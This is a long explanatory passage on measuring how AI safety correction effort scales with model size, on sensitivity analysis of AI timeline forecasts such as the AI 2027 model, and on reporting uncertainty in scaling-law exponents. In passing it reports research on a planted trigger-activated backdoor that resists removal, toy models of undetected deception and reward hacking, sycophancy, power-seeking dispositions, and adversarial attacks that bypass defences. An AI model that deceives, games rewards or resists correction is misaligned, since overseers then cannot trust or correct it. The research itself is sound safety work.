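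For the second measurement, Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with the same recipe at every size. Each model stayed frozen while a small add-on learned the correction, and the effort was the number of examples needed to reach the target without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. There were three main risks:

- Truthfulness: the model may choose the false answer to at most 10% of questions.
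- Stated dispositions: at most 5% of its answers may be risky ones, such as wanting power or refusing correction.
- Sycophancy: it may side with a view the user has just stated at most 55% of the time, where 50% is the neutral level.

With effort measured in compute, the exponents were −0.05 for truthfulness, 0.48 for dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy. Over the 144-fold increase in size from the smallest model to the largest, the fitted compute falls by about a fifth for truthfulness and rises 11-fold for dispositions and 83-fold for sycophancy.

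The table shows how safety's share of the budget changes with size for three values of β. The intervals are wider than the usual 95% ones because they allow for multiple comparisons. Under Canale's rule, an answer counts as settled only if the whole interval lies more than 0.1 above β or more than 0.1 below it.

| Risk | Exponent of effort | Fixed budget (β = 0) | Same data at every size (β = 1) | Compute-optimal training (β = 2) |
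|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam filters | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Truthfulness | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Undetermined | Falls | Falls |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Rises | Undetermined | Falls |

Canale makes only the comparison with β = 1. The same measurements look reassuring if the budget follows compute-optimal training but worrying if it is fixed. The last column is the least certain because larger models in a compute-optimal family train on more data, which could also change α.

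For Qwen2.5, even β = 1 is an assumption, since the developer hasn't published how much data each size received. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for each of the others. Those estimates would put β at about 0.9 between the smallest and largest models, which is too close to 1 to change any of the Qwen2.5 results.

The truthfulness result also depends on how the target is set. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had almost reached the target. When Canale instead set a relative target, requiring each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (or −0.05 when recalculated with a simpler stopping rule) to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1.00. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under a relative target.

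Before correction, sycophancy increased with model size, from 61% agreement to 96%, but larger models did not generally need more examples to correct it. The first run at 72 billion parameters was an exception and needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then added two more runs at that size, which each needed between 128 and 256. Including them lowers the estimated exponent from 0.89 to 0.83, but it remains undetermined.

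These results come from a single-author preprint whose computing cost about $360. It used one training method and one kind of two-choice test for each risk. Its measure of effort excludes finding the failures and checking the corrections, although evaluation took 45% to 71% of the GPU time for models with 3 billion or more parameters. Exponents measured on one model family may not apply to another, as Wu and Wei found for safety probes. Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

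*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning tasks for robots. The share of safe plans rose with model size, but only 0.45 times as fast as the share of workable plans (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55). Nearly all of the safety gain came from better planning. The study compares safety with ability and doesn't measure the effort of correcting a model, so it can give a different impression from Canale's results without contradicting them.

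### Why small models give exponents that are too low

The Qwen2.5 exponents describe the whole range of model sizes, but the slopes were steeper among the larger models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent is 0.63 for truthfulness, instead of −0.05, and 0.59 for dispositions, instead of 0.48. Curved fits give slopes of 1.15 and 0.99, respectively, at 72 billion parameters. These estimates are very imprecise (the interval for 1.15 runs from 0.04 to 2.34), and Canale calculated them after seeing the results. Still, they mean that safety's share of the budget may have stopped falling by the top of the range.

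A repeat on the newer Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, gave exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. Excluding the smallest model raises the exponent for dispositions to 0.85.

Rising slopes are what one would expect if the total effort is a sum of several power laws. On logarithmic axes, the slope of such a sum is the average of the separate exponents, each weighted by its term's share of the total:

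slope = w₁·α₁ + w₂·α₂ + …

As N grows, the term with the largest exponent makes up more of the total, so the slope rises towards that exponent. A straight line fitted to small models averages the slopes over their range, so its slope is lower than the true slope at the top of that range and at every larger size. The loss law bends for the same reason, because its floor is a power law with an exponent of zero, which is larger than the negative exponents of the other two terms.

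Canale illustrates this with a toy model in which testers find and correct three kinds of failure. Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) have an exponent of 0.6, sycophancy has 1, and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) has 1.15. A fit to four sizes spanning a factor of about eight gives 0.91, which suggests that correction is getting relatively cheaper. Extending the toy model to larger sizes gives these numbers of failures:

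| Size relative to the smallest model | Jailbreaks | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | True slope | Actual total divided by fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 8.3 | 142 | 249 | 228 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 30,000 | 56,000 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 160,000 | 30 million | 159 million | 1.13 | 7.2 |

The line fits closely within the fitted range, but at a million times the starting size it accounts for only one in seven failures. In the toy model, each correction permanently uses up some of the AI model's capacity. If the AI model doubles in size each time, it runs out of capacity after about 22 doublings, even though the exponent of 0.91 implied that it never would. Canale chose these exponents for illustration, and real corrections don't use up capacity in this way. But the fit would underestimate failures at larger sizes for any sum of power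 laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. If some failures level off or disappear in larger models, the fit can overestimate them instead.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) gives a reason to expect the answer to vary with the kind of risky behaviour. Across 255 models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, groups of risky behaviours changed in different ways as scale increased, which an average over all of them would not show.

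Failures that nobody detects make the problem worse. The toy model also includes deception, which testers never find and which has an exponent of 1.3. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, Canale planted a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switched on. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of five sizes, so Canale could not estimate an exponent for cases where the developer doesn't know what to look for.

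### Attackers have budgets too

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender puts more compute into adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of attack compute against defence compute was below 1 at every model size they studied. Doubling the defence compute therefore less than doubled the attack compute needed, so the attacker gained an advantage if both sides doubled their compute.

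However, larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence relative to pretraining. If that continues, attacks could eventually take more compute than defence, though Howe and colleagues trained defences only on models of up to about 12 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, size did not reliably protect models, and a fiftyfold increase in parameters made some spam filters easier to attack.

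A slope of 1 is the threshold only if both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the defender's compute grows g-fold and the attacker's h-fold, the defender needs a slope of at least ln h / ln g to keep up. For example, if the defender's compute grows 100-fold and the attacker's grows 10-fold, a slope of 0.5 is enough.

Canale's exponent of 0.60 also assumes that attackers use the same number of search steps against every model. Each model faced an attack with 128 steps, and each step takes compute proportional to N, so the attacker's compute grew as N. If attackers also increased the number of steps as N^κ, the defence exponent would become roughly 0.60 + κ/s, where s is the slope that Howe and colleagues measured, because resisting h times as many steps takes h^(1/s) times the defence compute. Since s is below 1, a κ of 0.4 would push the exponent above 1. The calculation assumes the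 same s at every model size and covers only attacks like those used in training. An attack that put its text at the start of the input, instead of the end, got past the defences of models of every size.

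## How can a sensitivity analysis show what a conclusion depends on?

Canale's comparison of safety effort with budgets gave different answers for different values of β, and the training-run ceiling moved when Epoch AI changed the batch-size law. A sensitivity analysis tests for such dependence by changing a model's inputs and recalculating its output. Leamer made the general case for this kind of testing in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983). Economists tried many regressions and published a few, so readers couldn't tell whether a conclusion would survive a different but equally reasonable choice of regression. He showed, for example, that whether executions appeared to deter murder in US data depended on which other variables the analyst thought important.

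The methods below are ordered from quickest to most laborious, and the invented example can illustrate all of them. In that example, an error rate has to fall by a factor of k within eight years while compute grows g-fold a year, and the crossing time is ln k / (α·ln g). So far k was 4 and g was 5. Now k can be anywhere from 3 to 5 and g anywhere from 4 to 5, while the fitted exponent α is still 0.13 with a standard error of 0.02. With k and g at the middle of their ranges, 4 and 4.5, the crossing time is 7.1 years.

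### One input at a time

The quickest test moves one input across its range and holds the others at their central values:

| Input | Range | Crossing time (years) | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.169 to 0.091 | 5.5 to 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Required fall k | 3 to 5 | 5.6 to 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Growth of compute g | 5 to 4 | 6.6 to 7.7 | 1.1 |

The exponent matters most, and the growth rate can't change the answer by itself. But this test doesn't include the combination of a high k and a low g. Together they delay the crossing to 8.9 years even if the exponent is 0.13, and to 12.8 years if it is 0.091.

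Changing one input at a time misses more combinations as the number of inputs grows. If each input's range is one side of a box, this method only tests points inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With three inputs, that ball fills about half of the box, and with ten it fills 0.25%. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed highly cited papers and found that many still used this method for models where it isn't adequate.

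### The break-even exponent

Instead of asking how far the date moves, a forecaster can check whether the break-even exponent is plausible. With k = 4 and g = 4.5 it is 0.115, well inside the fitted range of 0.091 to 0.169, so the data don't settle the question. Repeating the calculation for other values of k and g takes a few minutes:

| | g = 4 | g = 4.5 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 0.099 (94%) | 0.091 (97%) | 0.085 (99%) |
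| k = 4 | 0.125 (60%) | 0.115 (77%) | 0.108 (87%) |
| k = 5 | 0.145 (22%) | 0.134 (43%) | 0.125 (60%) |

The percentages are the chances that the true exponent is above the break-even value. If a threefold fall in the error rate is enough, the answer is yes almost regardless of the exponent. If a fivefold fall is needed, the chance of a yes is about 50% or lower. Anyone acting on this forecast should probably find out what error rate the company will accept before paying for more training runs.

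The same method works for the other inputs. With the exponent at 0.13 and k at 4, the answer would change only if compute grew less than 3.8-fold a year, which is outside the range.

A break-even value is most useful when estimates fall on both sides of it. For the elasticity of substitution σ, the break-even value is 1, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are 2.58 and −0.10. The disagreement is then about which estimate to believe, and calculating either one more precisely won't resolve it.

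### Sampling every input at once

A Monte Carlo analysis randomly draws a value for every input, calculates the crossing time, and repeats this thousands of times. If α follows a normal distribution and all values of k and g in their ranges are equally likely, the median crossing time is 7.1 years, with a 95% range from 4.9 to 10.6 years, and 74% of draws meet the target within eight years. With 10,000 draws, the random error in that percentage is about 0.4 points.

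The forecaster who assumes an exponent of 0.10 can run the same simulation, varying only k and g, and gets 16% instead of a definite no. The two forecasters still disagree about as much as they did before allowing for variation in these inputs.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the spread of the results among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned that input's true value:

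S_i = Var(E[Y | x_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output and x_i is the input. For most models this takes many thousands of runs, but the example is simpler because the crossing time is a product. Its logarithm is a sum, and the variances of independent terms add up. The variances are 0.0252 for the exponent, 0.0118 for k and 0.0018 for g, so the exponent accounts for 65% of the total, k for 30% and g for 5%.

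These shares are for the date of the crossing. For whether the crossing happens within eight years, the exponent alone accounts for about 46% of the variance, k for 15% and g for 3%. The remaining 36% comes from combinations of inputs, because a change in k, for example, only alters the answer if the other inputs have put the crossing near eight years. Including its combinations, the exponent is involved in about 82% of the variance, and it is the most important input on either measure.

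### Refitting under every defensible specification

All of these results assume an error rate with no floor. Sampling inputs can't reveal the effect of that assumption, because the formula fixes the floor at zero. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible choices, refits the model under every combination and reports all the results. A specification curve is a chart of those results in order of size.

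For the invented example, take floors of 0%, 10% and 20% of today's error rate, three values of k and two of g. That makes 18 specifications. Each floor gets its own refitted exponent, so all the curves still match the data closely. In the table, the earlier date in each cell is for g = 5 and the later one for g = 4:

| Floor | Refitted exponent | Years for k = 3 | Years for k = 4 | Years for k = 5 |
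|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.130 | 5.3–6.1 | 6.6–7.7 | 7.7–8.9 |
| 10% | 0.138 | 6.1–7.1 | 8.1–9.4 | 9.9–11.5 |
| 20% | 0.147 | 7.5–8.8 | 11.7–13.6 | Never |

Only eight of the 18 specifications meet the eight-year target: five of the six without a floor, two with a 10% floor and one with a 20% floor. The 74% from the Monte Carlo analysis applies only to the top row. The refitted exponents differ by less than one standard error, yet the floors used in fitting them can change the forecast from a date in the 2030s to never. If the functional form is in doubt, a better estimate of the exponent is much less useful than the Sobol indices suggest.

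Eight out of 18 specifications doesn't mean a 44% probability, because the specifications aren't equally plausible. Adding five more floors above 10% would also lower the share without any new evidence.

METR did something similar for the time horizons behind many recent forecasts. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one way of correcting for noise in the estimated task lengths lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but the correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping task length at eight hours lowers them by 10–15%. At the fastest of METR's doubling times, 88.6 days, a 30% reduction would delay a forecast by half a doubling, or about a month and a half, and a 60% reduction would delay it by four months. The choice of starting year for the trend had a larger effect, moving the forecast date for month-long tasks by more than a year.

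### Ranges that are too narrow

A sensitivity analysis reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst puts in. If the second forecaster had reported a standard error of 0.005 instead of 0.02, the exponent's share of the variance would fall from 65% to 10%, and the chance of meeting the target would rise from 74% to 85%. k would then appear to be the main source of uncertainty. For the forecaster who fixes the exponent at 0.10, the exponent's share is zero because a fixed input has no variance.

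A sensitivity analysis can easily understate how much a forecast depends on an exponent, because published intervals are often too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval for their third method that was about 50 times narrower than it should have been. Anyone who used it in a Monte Carlo analysis would have concluded that the compute-optimal exponent hardly mattered.

### Inputs that move together

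Monte Carlo sampling usually treats inputs as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise. This is reasonable for α, k and g, which come from separate sources, but wrong for constants from the same fit. Hammett warned about this for the height and slope of a line.

For the earlier line through five measurements between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, with k = 4 and g = 5, sampling the height and slope together gives a 79% chance of meeting the target. Sampling them independently gives 74% if the height is measured at the smallest run, and 57% if it is measured at 1 FLOP, where the logarithm is zero. The choice of reference point can't affect what the data imply, so the difference between 74% and 57% comes entirely from sampling the height and slope independently.

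To sample the two together, the analyst needs their correlation, which most fitting software reports. With the height measured at the smallest run, it is 0.82 here. Each draw takes two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, and sets

α = 0.13 + 0.02·z₁

height = fitted height + 0.049·(0.82·z₁ + 0.58·z₂)

The height is a base-10 logarithm with a standard error of 0.049. A draw with a steep slope usually has a high starting point too, because the line has to pass near the data. A bootstrap is safer for laws with more constants, or with a curved trade-off between floor and exponent, as long as each forecast takes all its constants from the same refit.

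Ignoring a correlation can also make a forecast look too certain. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) adds up the time AI needs to close several gaps in ability, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. If one gap takes longer than expected, the others probably will too, so the forecast samples these times with a correlation of 0.7. For six equally uncertain gaps, that makes the standard deviation of the total about 2.1 times as large as it would be with independent sampling.

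### The AI 2027 timelines model

That forecast was part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast predicts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two models extends METR's trend from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, with a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9). Lifland's central estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed the 10% figure and gave it no range.

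If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

t = t₁·(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, this total cannot exceed t₁/(1 − d), however large n is. With t₁ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months of the start.

A blogger who writes as titotal pointed out that this limit doesn't depend on the length of tasks AI can do today. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of ten years from three starting points, leaving out the model's other adjustments. The last column is for the version that the AI Futures Project recommended in reply:

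| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Same curve, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 seconds | 8.3 years | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years | 162 years |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the faster-than-exponential forecast by only eight months. The starting horizon was the only input taken directly from measurement, yet it had almost no effect in these runs, while d had a large one. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the forecast from 3.1 years to 4.2 when the starting horizon is 15 minutes. These runs finish early and made up nearly half of the total, so they strongly influenced the overall median.

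AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that the starting horizon should not be changed without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a less capable system must have a longer doubling time. The whole curve should therefore shift to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. With that shift, the forecast is extremely sensitive to today's horizon, as the last column shows.

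This is a fair point about correlated inputs, and it answers the objection that the curve is absurd, but the forecast still depends just as much on d. AI Futures Project supports its assumption about d with conceptual arguments, since it agrees that the recent speed-up in METR's data is weak evidence. One argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Another is that very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on them should come faster. In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic were less sure of the first argument, noting that the horizon stays finite as long as success rates keep falling towards zero on longer tasks.

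Lifland also estimated d from his own experience of coding, without looking at what it implied for the forecast. He got about 0.93 by comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time limit is 64 months when d is 0.93 and 15 months when d is 0.7. He treats these estimates as rough intuitions, but they suggest how wide the range for d would have had to be to reflect the uncertainty about it.

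### What the authors changed

The first revision, made in May 2025 after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change separately, which is a one-at-a-time analysis. Allowing for diminishing returns to research added 13 months. Starting only a quarter of runs with faster-than-exponential growth, and making such growth more likely as horizons lengthen, added five months. Replacing the fixed 10% with a range added one month.

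That last figure doesn't show that d is unimportant. Spreading an input evenly around its old value moves some runs earlier and others later, so the median barely moves even if each run changes a lot. To learn how much d matters, one has to look at the spread of the results or change d's central value.

Titotal's critique also exposed a bug. The model assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research before a superhuman coder arrives, from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 8.5. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing this added about nine months to the forecast. With all the corrections, AI Futures Project puts the median arrival date at November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%. It considers a change of that size normal for the field and still thinks a rough model is better than intuition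 alone.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), run with Lifland's inputs, puts the median arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the original model did. Changes to the model account for more of that shift than new evidence does. Two of the years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before a superhuman coder arrives, and about one each from updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and treating compute for experiments as an input.

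Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, tested how the shape of the trend affects the forecast. With his inputs, the new model predicts full automation of coding in 2029. A pure exponential moves that to 2034, but an exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030. So the effect of the shape depends heavily on the doubling time, and changing only one of them would not show this. He also doubted that he should have kept his other inputs fixed, because the horizon required for full automation depends on how one interprets very long horizons.

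The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) acknowledges that disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth "can lead to vastly different predictions". To rely less on the shape of the curve, it adds forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 at the time of the update, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at full automation, which puts full automation 21 months later.

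In this version, today's level matters. It takes about 44 months starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he considers close to a lower bound, and 13 months starting from 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey. But engineers' uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, so some of the uncertainty is now about the curve's starting point instead of its shape.

Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him a little more confident. But he guessed the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had chosen the inputs. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

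## How should uncertainty in an exponent be reported?

Readers can check a forecast for bias or mistakes only if they know where its exponents came from, and papers on scaling laws often leave that out. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 such papers and counted how many gave each kind of information:

| Information in the paper | Papers (out of 51) |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
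| Training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Method of evaluation | 29 |
| Method of curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen papers didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute, although a counting choice was the largest single source of error in Kaplan's exponent. Many papers didn't state how many data points they used for each fit. Most of those that did used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Only 13 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate.

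### What a reader needs

Li and colleagues propose a checklist for reproducing a fit. It covers the form of the law, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting algorithm. Someone checking a forecast also needs to see how much the conclusion depends on the exponent, so a full report would include:

- where each exponent came from, and whether anyone fitted it to the relation being forecast
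- the range of the data, the number of distinct scales, and the extrapolation distance
- the functional form, including whether it has a floor
- the fitting loss and the optimizer's starting points
- an interval for the exponent, and the method that produced it
- the joint uncertainty of all the fitted constants
- the break-even exponent

The fitting loss is easy to report and useful, because if another analyst finds a lower loss on the same data, the original optimizer missed the best fit. Starting points and optimizer settings vary a lot between papers, and Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that these choices can change a forecast substantially even when they barely affect the fitting loss.

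A paper can report the joint uncertainty in its constants as a covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each constant and the covariance of each pair. A file with a thousand refits is better, because readers can calculate any forecast from each refit. The break-even exponent, at which the answer changes, lets readers who disagree about the exponent see whether their own value would change it.

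### How to get an interval

The delta method treats the forecast as a linear function of the fitted constants near their best values. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used it for models that learn from images and their captions. They fitted the error rate as a function of compute C, with the law A·(C + B)^(−α) + E, and calculated the variance of each prediction as

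σ² = Jᵀ·Cov(θ̂)·J

θ̂ denotes the four fitted constants, and Cov(θ̂) is their covariance matrix. J lists how much the prediction changes for a small change in each constant. The 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus t·σ, where t comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of data points minus the number of constants.

Calculating the interval from the covariance matrix is quick and includes the correlations between constants, but it always gives a symmetric interval. The crossing time in the invented example is far from linear in the exponent, and a linear approximation put both ends of its interval too early. The method is also unreliable when the data barely constrain the floor, because the covariance matrix describes only a small region around the best fit.

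Cagnetta and colleagues used a simple version for their theoretical exponent, γ/(2β):

Δα = √[(Δγ/(2β))² + (γ·Δβ/(2β²))²]

For WikiText, the error in β contributes 0.024 and the error in γ contributes 0.009, for a combined error of about 0.025. Measuring β more precisely would therefore improve the prediction more than measuring γ more precisely. The formula has no term for correlation between the two errors, so it treats them as independent, even though both exponents are measured from the same text.

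A bootstrap can give lopsided intervals and doesn't need a linear approximation. Each resampled dataset needs its own full search for the best fit. Besiroglu and colleagues traced Chinchilla's narrow interval to refits that stopped early. The bootstrap also assumes that the resampled items are independent. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) found that fits improve a lot if they include intermediate checkpoints from each training run. But checkpoints from one run share a random seed and settings, so a bootstrap should resample whole runs.

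To compute a profile likelihood, the analyst fixes the exponent at one value, refits all the other constants, and records how much worse the fit gets. Repeating this for many values shows which exponents fit the data nearly as well as the best one. If the noise is normal and its variance is known, the 95% interval contains every exponent that raises the sum of squared errors above its minimum by at most 3.84 times that variance.

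Suppose the five measurements in the invented example lay exactly on the fitted line. With the floor fixed at zero, the profile interval for the exponent is 0.091 to 0.169, as before. If the floor can take any value from zero up, the interval runs from 0.091 to about 0.38. For instance, a curve with an exponent of 0.30 and a floor at 84% of today's error rate passes within 12% of every measurement, which is less than the measurements' 16% scatter. The delta method would miss most of this range. A profile likelihood can also give a wrong interval if the optimizer fails to find the best refit at some values of the exponent.

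A Bayesian fit needs a prior for every constant and returns thousands of sets of constants that are plausible given the data. Each set gives its own forecast, so the range of forecasts accounts for correlations between the constants. But where the data don't constrain a constant well, the result depends heavily on the prior. In the invented example, the target is out of reach if the floor is 25% or more of today's error rate. A prior that spreads the floor evenly between 0% and 90% of that rate gives this a 72% chance before any data are used, and five noisy measurements wouldn't change that probability much. Readers need to see the prior, and preferably the result with a different one.

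### Why three scales are not enough

When Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ on WikiText, only the first few points of their curve had settled, so they fitted the exponent to three points. They found that a bootstrap from three points was "essentially degenerate" and used four for the error bar.

Bootstrapping a line fitted to three points can produce at most four different slopes, however many times a computer repeats it. Drawing three points with replacement from three gives 27 equally likely samples. Three of these contain only one distinct point, so they have no slope. Another 18 contain two distinct points, and the fitted line passes exactly through both, which gives at most three slopes. The remaining six contain all three points and give the original fit. With four points, the bootstrap can produce up to 19 slopes, which is still a crude distribution.

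Another version of the bootstrap keeps the scales fixed and resamples the residuals, the distances between the points and the fitted line. Every resample then includes every scale, but the residuals are too small because the line was fitted to the same points. Without a correction, the standard error is 42% too small for three points and 23% too small for five.

Fitting an exponent to more points usually reduces its standard error and brings different estimates of that error closer together. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted β to six points on WikiText, where the regression formula gave a standard error of 0.13 and the bootstrap gave 0.16. On TinyStories they had 15 points, and both methods gave 0.06.

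Running many models at the same few scales doesn't solve the problem. With 100 runs at each of three compute budgets, the bootstrap would treat the runs as 300 independent measurements, even though poor tuning at one budget would affect all 100 runs there.

Even a good interval applies only to the points in the fit. When Cagnetta and colleagues measured the data exponent directly on TinyStories, the first five points gave a 95% interval of 0.177 to 0.195, and the first 12 gave 0.149 to 0.175. These intervals come from the same experiment but don't overlap. Some drift was expected because models with a limited context stop benefiting fully from more data. A forecaster who reported only one of the intervals would hide the choice of how many points to fit.

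### Confidence, prediction and the type of curve

A confidence interval gives a range for the fitted curve, while a prediction interval gives a range for the next model's result, which will lie a little above or below the curve. Nezhurina and colleagues' formula gives a confidence interval. For CLIP, a method for training models to match images with captions, they predicted 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet after 12.8 billion training samples, with an interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An earlier team had measured 79.2%.

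The same law for MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions, did worse, predicting 82.0% with an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, while the model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on 12.8 billion samples reached 80.3%. They suggest that repeated data might explain why the CLIP prediction was slightly high, since the real model was trained on each image about nine times and the forecast assumed little repetition. Repetition could also explain the larger error for MaMMUT. But the formula also leaves out the scatter of individual models around the curve, so its interval is too narrow for judging a single model.

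The scatter matters most near the data. In the invented example, the prediction interval, which includes the scatter, is 2.4 times as wide as the confidence interval at the centre of the data but only 8% wider eight years ahead. Using a t distribution instead of a normal one lowers the chance of meeting the target from the 79% calculated earlier to 76%, and including the scatter lowers it further to 75%.

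Neither interval accounts for the error from fitting the wrong type of curve. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several loss laws to the lower-compute runs in Farseer, a large public collection, and predicted the 112 runs that used the most compute. The paper's own law was off by 0.6% on average. The Chinchilla law was off by almost four times as much, and by 3.5% for models near the best ratio of data to parameters. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) refitted each of its candidate laws to 200 bootstrap samples and predicted seven Farseer runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the fitted ones. The most accurate law also had the narrowest interval in that test, but in Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic example every good fit missed the true curve. Reporting a separate forecast for each plausible type of curve is safer than relying on one interval to cover them all.

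### Why dates need medians

A crossing time is proportional to 1/α, so it grows without limit as α approaches zero. If α has a normal distribution, the mean crossing time doesn't exist. There is always some probability that α is close to zero, and the corresponding times are so long that the average doesn't converge. Discarding negative exponents doesn't help, because the small positive ones cause the problem.

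In the invented example, the standard error is 0.02, so zero is 6.5 standard errors away and a simulation would never draw an exponent near it. If the standard error were 0.06, it would. An exponent of 0.0001 gives a crossing time of 8,600 years, and one such draw adds almost a year to the average of 10,000 draws. About half of all simulations of that size would include a crossing time at least that long, so two forecasters with identical inputs could easily report different means.

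The median and other quantiles don't have this problem. The 90th percentile of the crossing time is calculated from the 10th percentile of the exponent, and an exponent of zero or below means the target is never reached. With a standard error of 0.06, the median is still 6.6 years, the 80% range is 4.2 to 16 years, and the chance of never reaching the target is 1.5%. The 97.5th percentile is about 70 years, which a reader would not guess from the median.

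### Testing on larger runs

The most convincing check is to predict a larger run before training it. The Marin project did this with Delphi, a suite of open models trained with a single recipe. It fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP, over 300 times larger. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models.

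Delphi's 0.2% error is very good even after allowing for the floor. If Delphi's floor were about as large a share of the loss as Chinchilla's, an error of 0.2% of the total loss would be 1.6% of the reducible loss, equivalent to a difference of about 10% in compute. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar success in particle physics. It used runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP to predict the results of five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute, and the biggest error was 0.66%.

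Different laws fitted to the same Delphi runs can differ widely in accuracy. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on seven larger Delphi runs, three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The Delphi team's forecast of loss was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla law fitted to 81 smaller runs was off by 0.149. For losses between 2 and 3, an error of 0.018 is 0.6% to 0.9%, so the 0.2% error in the Delphi result was probably better than the forecast's typical accuracy, unless the two sources measured loss differently. The paper's own method did best, with an average error of 0.009, but its error grew from 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 at 10^23.

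Benchmark scores are harder to forecast. The Delphi team first predicted a smooth measure such as bits per byte, a form of loss, and then converted it to accuracy with an S-curve fitted to other models. Below about 10^21 FLOP, the models scored near chance, so the small runs gave almost no direct information about accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated the procedure with different numbers of models held out. The S-curve fitted well, but the forecast of bits per byte became inaccurate when enough of the larger models were held out, and even small errors in that forecast led to large errors in predicted accuracy.

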